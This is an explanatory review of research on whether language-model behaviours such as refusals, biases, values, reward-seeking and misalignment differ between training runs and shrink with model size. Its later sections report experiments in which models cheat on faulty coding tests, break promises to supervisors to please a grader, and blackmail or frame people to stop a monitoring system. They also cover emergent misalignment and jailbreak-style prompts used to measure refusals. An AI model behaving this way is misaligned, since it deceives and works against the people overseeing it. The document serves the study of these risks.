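This is the best evidence so far that the predictions of language models average out with size. It shows agreement in individual predictions, which is a stronger result than agreement in average loss. The five runs include one of the two outliers with 410 million parameters, so the trend at the largest size may be understated. However, all five sizes are far below those of commercial models, and the smaller models had far more training text per parameter.

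Agreement also varied by type of token. Runs came to agree on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. We would expect this from the theory, since rare tokens provide few training examples. An average over ordinary text consists mostly of common tokens, so it can hide disagreement about rare ones.

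Some specific errors recur in every run. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, models favor "John", the name that occurs twice, and only later learn to suppress it. All nine additional runs with 160 million parameters went through this stage. At the lowest point, they chose the right name 27.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Single runs with 410 million and one billion parameters showed the same dip. But the repeated runs all used models of one size, so they do not show whether the depth of the dip varies less in larger models.

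### Scores with two peaks

For some abilities, the runs form two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than those in training. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

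This can explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose the share of successful runs rises steadily across four increasing sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%, and a researcher trains one model at each size. About 54% of the time, the researcher will see a single jump from failure to success, which can occur at any of the three steps. About 39% of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

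Zhao and colleagues also tested larger language models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. To save compute, they took pretrained models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models again on news text mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. They also trained 80 small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions.

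The question-forming task resembles the choice between a cue and a proxy. "The dog will sleep" becomes "Will the dog sleep?" whether one moves the main auxiliary verb or the first one. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The dog that can bark will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" Both rules fit every training example of question formation, although other sentences in the data favored one or the other.

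| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 10% exam questions in the mixture | 0.5 billion parameters: one group near 0%, another at 25% or more | 1.5 billion parameters: all near or above 25% |
| Forming questions, mostly data that favor the correct rule | 3 layers: one group around 70% | 6 layers: most at 100%, some at 0% |

Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, and the group near 0% failed to answer in the required format at all. A larger model made the runs more alike here, but less alike in forming questions. The three-layer models applied neither rule consistently, so their scores were moderate and fairly similar. Each six-layer model applied one rule consistently, but the rule differed between runs. If every run scores either 0% or 100%, the normalized variance V is 1.

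Neither result shows a trend over a wide range of network sizes. The MMLU comparison has only two sizes, and most of the weights in each network started from the same pretrained values. In the question-forming task, models with more than six layers might all learn the correct rule, as wider networks eventually did in the four-cluster task. But some runs still learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences in the training data favored the correct one.

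Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups when they measured test loss, which can take any value, so the split does not result from scoring answers as right or wrong. The distribution of training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only training loss would not see that the runs had split.

### Adapting large models

Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds, and found a particularly large contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data. The percentage of words the models got wrong varied between runs by 0.04 points on new recordings of the same kind, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The run with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice.

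All six runs started from identical weights. In the linear model with a cue and a proxy, such runs would all agree when tested along a direction absent from the fine-tuning data. These runs disagreed, so fine-tuning must have changed them in ways that hardly show on familiar recordings. Ginjala and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and most of the variation remained on the measures they checked. They consider data order the likely main cause but did not rule out hardware noise.

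The seed also affected how much error rates differed between speakers. For the ethnic group with the highest error rate, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the usual uncertainty interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide. More training data did not steadily reduce the variation between seeds. The gap in error rates between ethnic groups varied 37% more across seeds with 460 hours of recordings than with 100, and slightly less with 960 hours than with 460.

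Ginjala and colleagues repeated the experiment using three seeds and a model four times as large. Error rates spanned 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually span a smaller range than six, which explains part of the apparent improvement on Common Voice. If scores are normally distributed, correcting for this gives a fall in standard deviation from about 3.4 to 1.6 points, so the variance fell between four- and fivefold, close to what would be expected under strong self-averaging. But with so few runs, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five even if size made no difference.

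Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a still larger model, with about 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token. One of their three runs scored almost 8 points below the other two, a larger difference than any they had found between recipes. They suggest that roughly one run in three may fail this way. Three runs are too few to support that estimate, since the 95% interval for the failure rate extends from about 1% to 91%.

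The same three runs were much more consistent in how they reasoned. The original model never wrote its reasoning in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning, all three runs almost always did, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Part of this consistency is a ceiling effect, because a model that already reasons entirely in Greek can't do so more often. The fine-tuning data also constrained this behavior directly, since they included tens of thousands of examples of reasoning in Greek. The experiment used a single size, so it does not test self-averaging, but it shows that a behavior can be stable between runs even when accuracy varies.

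## How much refusals, values and misaligned behavior vary between runs

Two training runs can reach the same loss but produce models that differ in which requests they refuse, which opinions they tend to express or whether they cheat. Pretraining takes so much compute that most experiments on these behaviors repeat only the fine-tuning of one pretrained model. Chang and colleagues repeated both stages, so their results can show how much each stage contributes to the variation in refusals.

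### Refusals in 150 models

Each of the 150 models, which had 1 billion parameters, answered 3,212 prompts written to get around refusals. Its response profile is here the list of its non-refusal rates. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between two profiles depended on what the models had in common:

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
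| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The same collection of text, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither the text nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

The order was the same for all 25 collections of text. A second pretraining run on the same text therefore changes which prompts a model refuses almost as much as pretraining on different text does. Answers to ordinary language tasks followed a different pattern in earlier BERT experiments that Chang and colleagues review, where a new pretraining seed changed the answers less than a new fine-tuning seed did.

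If all profiles vary by about the same amount from prompt to prompt, each correlation is the share of that variation that two models have in common. About 78% is then common to all 150 models, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others for every model. Of the remaining 22%, most comes from the pretraining run. The average non-refusal rate divides up differently:

| Source | Share of differences between profiles | Share of differences between average rates | 95% interval for the rates |
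|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 14% | 49% | 12 to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% | 11 to 37% |

The text seems to have the largest effect on how often a model fails to refuse, while the pretraining run seems to have the largest effect on which prompts it fails on. But the intervals for the rates are so wide that the pretraining run could matter more than the text for the rates too. The post-training seed accounts for a larger share of the variation in the rates than in the profiles, partly because a correlation between profiles ignores overall shifts. If a new seed raised the non-refusal rate by three points on every prompt, the old and new profiles would still have a correlation of 1.

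The average rate is fairly stable in absolute terms. The standard error for a single model is 3.44 percentage points and the mean is 53% by the automated judge's labels, so the normalized variance V is about 0.005, far below its maximum of 1. But the collections differ from one another by about as much as this standard error. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order found using all six models per collection.

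Differences between profiles show up clearly in single prompts. When one model fails to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model from the same pretraining run does too in 75.0% of cases. The figure is 60.9% for a model from a different run on the same text and 58.7% for a model trained on other text. Averages over many prompts show these differences less. On the 10% of prompts that one model refused least often, a model from another run on the same text failed to refuse 93.1% as often.

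A profile is distinctive enough to identify the run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other models to these references by correlation. The match was right for all 75, and with just 50 randomly chosen prompts it was right 98% of the time. A similar test for the collection of text was right for only 24 of 50 models (48%), compared with 4% expected by chance.

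Errors by the judge do not seem to explain these results. When the researchers labeled answers from four models themselves, the correlation within a pretraining run was 0.156 higher than the correlation between runs, compared with 0.203 higher using the judge's labels on the same answers. The interval for the 0.156 figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Replacing the safety training data with other public data hardly changed the difference (0.178 compared with 0.175).

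### Training again with the same seed

Reusing a pretraining seed does not reproduce a model's response profile. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same seed. Across these three runs, the response profiles of models from different runs had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.985 for models from a single run and 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds.

Sharing a seed therefore closes only about 18% of the gap between different runs and a single run. Hardware noise, perhaps with small software differences, is enough to produce the rest. Similarly, in Jordan's image classifiers, a tiny change to one weight caused about as much disagreement as a new seed. A developer who retrained a model with the same data and all the same seeds could still get one with different weak points.

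The crossed runs are consistent with this, as neither initialization nor data order had a detectable effect of its own. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the initialization, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. The intervals for these comparisons extend less than 0.01 in either direction, but they reflect only the choice of prompts.

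Small changes late in pretraining can also affect refusals. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and co-authors in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their training text but refused differently after identical post-training.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of drawing a fresh sample of documents by the same rules. In the random-field magnet, that kind of change reverses the outcome. It can explain less of the variation between training runs, because runs on the same text already differ nearly as much as runs on different text.

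### Does the difference shrink in larger models?

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller sizes for one of the collections of text:

| Parameters | Correlation within a pretraining run | Correlation between runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The gap is the share of the variation between prompts that is specific to the individual pretraining run. Under strong self-averaging, it would fall roughly in inverse proportion to model size, from 0.204 at 150 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1 billion. If it fell only as one over the square root of size, it would drop to about 0.08. The measured gap at 1 billion parameters was 0.171, and it was between 0.145 and 0.209 for every collection of text.

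The response profile is therefore very unlikely to be strongly self-averaging between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Variation between runs may decline slowly with size, but three runs per size are too few to establish this. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between pairs of pretraining runs ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, and this range is wider than the difference between the largest and smallest models.

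This does not show what happens in commercial models, which are much larger and go through longer post-training. The variation could start to fall in models larger than those Chang and colleagues tested, as it did in the four-cluster task once there were enough hidden neurons. More safety training could also bring non-refusal rates close to zero on most prompts. All models would then look alike on those prompts, but the remaining failures could still differ from run to run.

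### Cognitive biases

The pretrained model also strongly influences cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 of them. For each bias, they compared a model's responses to a neutral question and to a version that should trigger the bias, and scored the difference between −1 and 1. To test for anchoring, for instance, they first asked whether the model would allocate more than 74% of a budget, then how much it would allocate.

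Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose standard fine-tuned versions have opposite tendencies on some tests. On one test of belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion affects judgments about an argument's logic, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other model's, with three seeds for each combination.

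The fine-tuned models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. The fine-tuning seed added some variation, slightly more than it did for factual knowledge. The result also held for versions of two other pretrained models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text as well as in the random choices during pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a second pretraining run of OLMo would have the same biases as the first. If biases vary as little between runs as average refusal rates do, the training text would be the main reason for the difference between the two models. If they vary as much as refusal profiles do, much of what looks like a characteristic of OLMo could be due to chance in the one run its developers released.

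### Political values and social judgments

When fine-tuning data directly teach a disposition, seeds have little effect on it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0 to 100%. A model's agreement score is the number of its answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either majority.

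Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Liu and colleagues used SFT alone or followed it with direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. DPO trains the model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and GRPO rewards the better answers among several that the model produces. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score over three seeds.

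| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The training data have a much larger effect than the seed. With SFT alone, Llama's agreement score was 0.26 when 40% of the training answers were Democratic and 0.72 when 60% were. That difference is about 11 times the standard deviation between seeds. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO adds variation because different seeds lead the model to sample different answers, which earn different rewards.

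These figures are for questions that the training data covered but worded differently. Seeds may matter more for questions that the data did not cover, where the answer depends on how the model generalizes. The agreement score is an average over many questions, so it could stay the same even if individual answers changed. Every run started from one of three fixed pretrained models, so the figures exclude variation from pretraining.

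Models with the same neutral score can also respond differently to instructions, depending on how they became neutral. Liu and colleagues instructed some Llama models to switch to the other party's answer. Among models that were neutral after two stages of training, the instruction changed 58% of the relevant answers if the model had also been neutral after the first stage, but only 5 to 7% if the first stage had given it a clear preference for one party.

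Fine-tuning can have consistent side effects too. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write shorter, less formatted answers. The training data had nothing to do with social bias, but Han tested the model on 8,139 questions about people. None of the questions gave enough information to answer, so the correct response was to say that the answer is unknown.

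After training for the new style, the model named a person slightly more often than before with all three seeds, by an average of 0.82 percentage points. When Han used the same prompts with the original long answers, the rate fell with all three seeds, by an average of 1.53 points. But a version with short answers that kept expressions of uncertainty gave very different results across its three seeds. The variation between runs can therefore depend on details of the training data, even when the model, prompts and training method stay the same. All runs started from the same pretrained model, so a model from another pretraining run might respond differently to the same change of style.

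### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own actions, can teach a proxy in place of the intended goal, as with the mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese. A language model could similarly learn to do whatever it predicts the grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward. This reward-seeking looks the same as the intended behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

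To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader wanted one thing and the developer wanted the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A larger difference between the copies in following the grader indicates stronger reward-seeking.

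They applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

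This is strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run. On a set of coding tasks, Højmark and colleagues calculated a probability of almost 100% that the preference for the grader increased between the early and late versions. But that probability accounts only for the limited number of answers, not for differences between reinforcement learning runs. As they acknowledge, the evidence comes from a single run of one model family.

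They did repeat the fine-tuning used for the measurement, but on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They drew five samples from one pool of invented documents and trained a copy of the model on each. The documents described conflicting preferences about coding style, and the five copies used one of the two styles in 82 to 86% of their answers. Each copy gave only 200 to 245 usable answers, so sampling noise could spread the percentages for identical models over about 6 points. The copies may therefore not have differed.

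That result is reassuring about the measurement, but any two of the samples shared 81 to 84% of their documents, so independent samples might have produced more variation. All five copies also came from one model that had already finished its reinforcement learning. To find out whether reward-seeking itself is self-averaging, a developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning at several model sizes and apply the test to every run.

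Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one coding task, the training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The training's effect on reward-seeking thus differed between the two models, but with only one trained version of each, the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

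### Misalignment after reinforcement learning

Jose and Stastny did repeat the reinforcement learning, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. They then measured how often it behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or by framing a colleague. The misalignment score is an average of ten such measures.

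In five runs that started with the ordinary model and learned to cheat, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Before four other runs, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents that presented cheating as acceptable, hoping this would keep it from becoming misaligned. These runs scored higher, from 0.37 to 0.55. The difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.016) when they left out the monitoring test, on which the documents alone had made the model behave worse.

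If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.09, so a single run typically differs from its group's mean by 15 to 20%. Part of that difference is noise in the evaluation. A handful of runs per method is enough to compare two training methods, but one run would be a poor estimate of how misaligned a method makes its models.

Whether a run learns to cheat at all matters more than this spread. Runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. Their misalignment rose as the cheating began, a rise not seen in runs that never learned to cheat. If a training method leads to cheating in only some runs, misalignment scores can form two groups, much like the runs in the four-cluster task that succeed or get trapped. Training on the documents made runs learn to cheat sooner and more reliably.

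The four runs with documents appear to share one document-trained model, and all nine runs come from the same pretrained model. The p-value therefore accounts for chance in the reinforcement learning, but not in pretraining or document training. Repeating the document training could have produced a model that reacts differently. Jose and Stastny used only one model size, so their experiment does not test whether the spread between runs shrinks in larger models.

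### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

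Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model with three seeds and found that 27.7% of all 2,100 answers were misaligned. The 95% interval, from 21.3 to 34.6%, reflects the choice of questions, not the differences between seeds. The overall rate would be the same whether each run had a rate near 27.7% or the three had rates of 18, 28 and 37%.

Nadaf also found a reason to expect agreement between runs that start from the same model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model contained a small set of internal directions that distinguished reckless from careful speakers. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had changed along nearly the same direction.

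If the effect depends on a few directions already in the pretrained model, every fine-tuning run inherits them. Repeating the fine-tuning would then give similar results, as in the linear model with a cue and a proxy, but would reveal little about what would happen after a new pretraining run. Nadaf's measurements come from a single pretrained model, so they can't show how much the directions vary between pretraining runs.

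Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for fine-tuning runs that learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that had a lower training loss than another and also behaved clearly better on other questions. The largest improvement in behavior for a run with lower loss shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that it was mostly noise.

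This search suggests that training loss largely determines how misaligned the model becomes in this setting, whichever path training takes. But the runs all started from the same model, and the search varied learning schedules, not seeds. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached the same solution or different solutions that all produce misalignment.

They also found that the starting model partly determines which questions get misaligned answers. Its internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterward. A new pretraining run might therefore change which questions get misaligned answers even if the average rate of misalignment stayed the same, as happened with refusals.

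Emergent misalignment can also depend on details of the data that seem unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

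Rao and colleagues changed the training recipe, so this brittleness doesn't show that emergent misalignment fails to be self-averaging. Two random samples of the long answers would have nearly the same average length, so models trained on them could still behave alike. The result is a reason not to generalize from one dataset to another. Measuring how much the behavior varies within one recipe would require repeated runs on fresh samples.

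*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces *EMERGE*, a benchmark that tests for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways.

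They trained each of the 104 combinations only once, so the differences between models, including those of different sizes, may partly be differences between runs. For most datasets they trained a second version on harmless answers with the same seed, and they argue that randomness therefore can't explain the difference between the two versions. That follows only if a shared seed gives both runs the same random deviations. In the pretraining runs of Chang and colleagues, sharing a seed hardly made the results more alike, even when the data were identical. Fine-tuning may be less sensitive to small disturbances than pretraining, but repeating even ten of the 104 combinations with a second seed would show how large the differences between runs are.

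## Arguments over whether a network's goals should behave like averages

Nobody has repeated the full training of large models at several sizes and compared their goals. Both those who expect goals to be the same from run to run and those who expect them to vary therefore argue from what is known about networks in general. The solvable models help check these arguments by showing which conditions each argument depends on.

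### Laws for coarse statistics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a theory they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, not the value of any single weight. Their main example is test loss. Another is sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss around the current weights. In gradient descent on a full training set with learning rate η, sharpness rises and then hovers near 2/η, as they show for three architectures.

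They also describe the Discretization Hypothesis, a belief shared by many theorists that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinitely large one. If training always produced the same infinite network, real runs would differ only by noise that shrinks with size, in both their goals and their loss. But training can have more than one outcome even in the infinite limit. In the two-cluster task, the signs of two starting weights decide whether training succeeds, even with infinitely many inputs.

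Simon and colleagues don't extend their case to goals. They warn that most large-scale statistics follow no simple law, or seem to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity. They divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology, and place goals and personality in psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics.

Still, a quantity can be self-averaging without a law that predicts it. Every model trained with the same recipe might refuse 12% of some set of requests, even if no theorist could derive that figure. A developer would then measure the rate on one model, as an engineer measures the stiffness of a steel on one sample.

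### Shared representations

If separately trained networks learn to represent the world in the same way, they may also develop the same goals. Simon and colleagues review evidence for the premise. Networks with different initializations, widths, architectures and even training tasks often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows with size and performance. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that capable networks converge on one representation.

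How much convergence researchers find depends on how they measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two distortions. Unrelated networks have similarity scores above zero by chance, and this chance score depends on their width. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which inflates the scores of deep networks. If the scores were independent, the best of the 100 chance scores between two ten-layer networks would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 1,600 between two forty-layer networks about 3.4. Correcting for both distortions removed most of the reported convergence in overall geometry, but networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbors.

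*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more agreement. In vision and language models, relations among inputs converged at large scales as well as among neighbors, but exact distances converged much less.

Even identical representations would not show that two networks have the same goal. Two networks could both represent the cheese and the corner of the maze, with the same activity in every layer but the last. If one network's last layer steers toward the cheese and the other's toward the corner, every comparison of their earlier layers will still give a perfect score. A shared representation narrows the possible goals, since a network can hardly pursue something it doesn't represent. But the network from every run is likely to represent both the intended goal and a proxy that predicts reward well in training.

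Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason to separate abilities from goals. He expects that capable systems will slide into a common "well" of general ability, and that as they do, their alignment will not generalize as far as their abilities. He is arguing that goals may go wrong, not that they vary between runs, since all runs could end up with the same wrong goal.

### Gas molecules and super weights

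Skeptics of AI safety sometimes hear that nobody can secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers. One reply, which circulated online in 2026, is that people do secure engines containing 10^23 gas molecules. Large collections often obey laws much simpler than a list of their parts, so the number of parameters is not an obstacle by itself. The person who made this argument did not claim that aligning a superintelligent system would be easy.

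The argument is right for a sum of independent contributions. If each contribution varies as much as its own mean, the relative deviation of the sum is 1/√N, which is about 3 parts in a trillion for 10^23 molecules and 2 parts in a million for 175 billion weights. Both are small enough to ignore.

The contributions must also be small and independent. If one component supplies 10% of a total and varies by 50% between runs, the total varies by at least 5%, however many other independent components there are. Critics of the gas analogy say that networks contain such components, and cite super weights, single weights whose removal ruins a language model. When Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few of them to zero in OLMo-7B, its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Four other models collapsed in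 the same way.

In five other models, removing the weights of largest magnitude had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the researchers chose the weights differently. In the models that collapsed, they removed weights at positions that earlier work had found by tracing unusually strong activity inside the network.

However, showing that a trained network depends on one weight does not show that its behavior would vary between training runs. An engine stops without its fuel pump, yet engines from the same production line perform almost identically because each has a working pump. Super weights would make a disposition vary between runs only if their effect on it also varied. If every run produced a super weight, perhaps in a different place, the network's loss and goals could still be stable across runs.

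Subramanian and colleagues' training experiments suggest that fine-tuning spreads its effect across many weights. Training only 4,096 super weights reduced the smaller OLMo model's accuracy on science questions from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. They also used LoRA, a common method that limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, in this case eight. Freezing the 1,000 weights that LoRA had changed most made almost no difference to accuracy (62.8% compared with 62.7%).

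Averaging depends on the number of independent directions that affect the behavior, and a change spread over millions of weights can still follow only a few directions. Nadaf's finding that a small set of directions carries emergent misalignment is therefore stronger evidence against the gas analogy than super weights are.

Another version of the analogy concerns the direction of training. Unusually high pressure in one region of a gas evens out, and similarly, if a language model predicts its training text worse than it could, further training tends to remove the fault. People who argue this way concede that this applies only to the training distribution. If the data never vary along a direction, such as the one separating the cue from the proxy in the linear model, training has no error to correct there.

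### Weather and climate

Others think that predicting a network's behavior is more like forecasting the weather than calculating a planet's average temperature. In a weather forecast, a small error in the measured starting state grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. A planet's average temperature is easier to calculate because the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs.

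Training resembles weather in that changing a single weight early on can send a network to a different solution. But Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights of the altered and unaltered networks doesn't grow exponentially, the way it would in a simple chaotic system. Warming up the learning rate makes training more stable, though no combination of settings they tried removed the sensitivity near initialization.

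Climate can be predictable even when weather is not. Similarly, a behavior rate is an average over prompts and might be steady even if single answers are not, which is roughly the pattern that Chang and colleagues found for refusals. But the comparison fails for differences between training runs, because a trained network's weights stay fixed, whereas the atmosphere keeps changing and one planet's long-term average includes all the kinds of weather it passes through. If half of all runs produce networks that follow the cue and half produce networks that follow the proxy, observing one network for any length of time will not reveal how the other half behave.

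### Many drives that fit the same training

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that training a powerful AI twice might give it different preferences each time. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the book's website, explains why a single result is hard to predict. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, and the AI would most likely acquire a mixture of them.

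Even if many drives are possible, training runs won't necessarily differ in which ones they acquire. A perceptron has a huge number of solutions that fit its examples, and nearly all of them have the same error on new examples. A mixture of many drives may also be more stable than a single one. Suppose training produces 100 independent drives with the same average strength, each of which varies by 20% between runs. Their total strength varies by only 2%. But if the AI grows more capable and acts only on its strongest drive, two runs will have the same strongest drive only 1% of the time. Whether goals behave like averages therefore depends on how the drives combine, which neither side can yet describe for a real network.

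Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the choice between solutions mathematically, with a result from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks. Take a simple but slightly inaccurate solution A, which could be a misaligned shortcut, and an accurate but complex solution B. With P training examples, the log-odds of A against B are approximately

Λ = (λ_B − λ_A) ln P − (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) P,

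where ℓ is the loss of a solution and λ measures its complexity. A low λ means that many nearby weight settings work about as well. If the complexities differ by 50 and the losses by 0.001, Λ is about +476 with 100,000 examples and −309 with a million. The preference reverses at about 670,000 examples.

This result can support either side. It explains how training could favor a shortcut even when the data specify the intended behavior perfectly, but it also implies that runs with the same amount of data nearly always agree, except near the crossover. Even if A and B fit the data equally well, the odds of A over B are roughly P^(λ_B − λ_A) to 1. With a million examples and a complexity difference of 1, the odds are roughly a million to one in favor of the simpler solution. With equal fit, runs would differ only if A and B were also equally complex, as the cue and the proxy are in the linear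 model.

The formula holds for a Bayesian learner, but gradient descent may not find the solutions that learner favors. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one case in which gradient descent seems to match the Bayesian learner. Small networks resembling language models, trained on regression, first approached a simple general solution and later settled on a complex one that memorized the training tasks, which is the order the formula suggests.

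People who think deep learning is regular also point out that curved paths of low training loss connect the solutions that different runs reach. These paths are weak evidence about goals. In the linear model, training loss is constant even along the straight line from a run that follows the cue to one that follows the proxy, yet the disposition reverses halfway along that line.

### Path dependence

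Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) provide terms for this disagreement in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They call training path-dependent if a model's behavior is sensitive to the details of the training process. When path dependence is strong, the circuits a network learns early vary between runs, persist to the end of training and shape everything learned later. When it is weak, new circuits replace the old ones, and every run ends with the same result regardless of the order in which it learned things.

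They split the idea into eight properties that may vary separately. One is variance across runs, and they ask whether "deceptiveness" and "goal" would vary between runs of more capable models. Another is whether the differences form a continuous spectrum or a few distinct clusters. If there are clusters, a model might answer five closely related questions all with yes or all with no, but never with a mixture. A stable cluster would also resist small changes to the weights. A nudge toward the other cluster would have a lasting effect only if it pushed the network over the barrier between them, as in a physical system with two stable states, and then the change would be permanent.

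Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency between runs tends to come with inconsistency over time, which would make an early check a poor guide to the final model. The solvable models include all four combinations, so neither kind of consistency implies or excludes the other.

| Case | Do runs agree? | Does an early check predict the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and proxy, random starts, no weight decay | No | Yes |
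| Cue and proxy, all runs start from one pretrained network | Yes | Yes |
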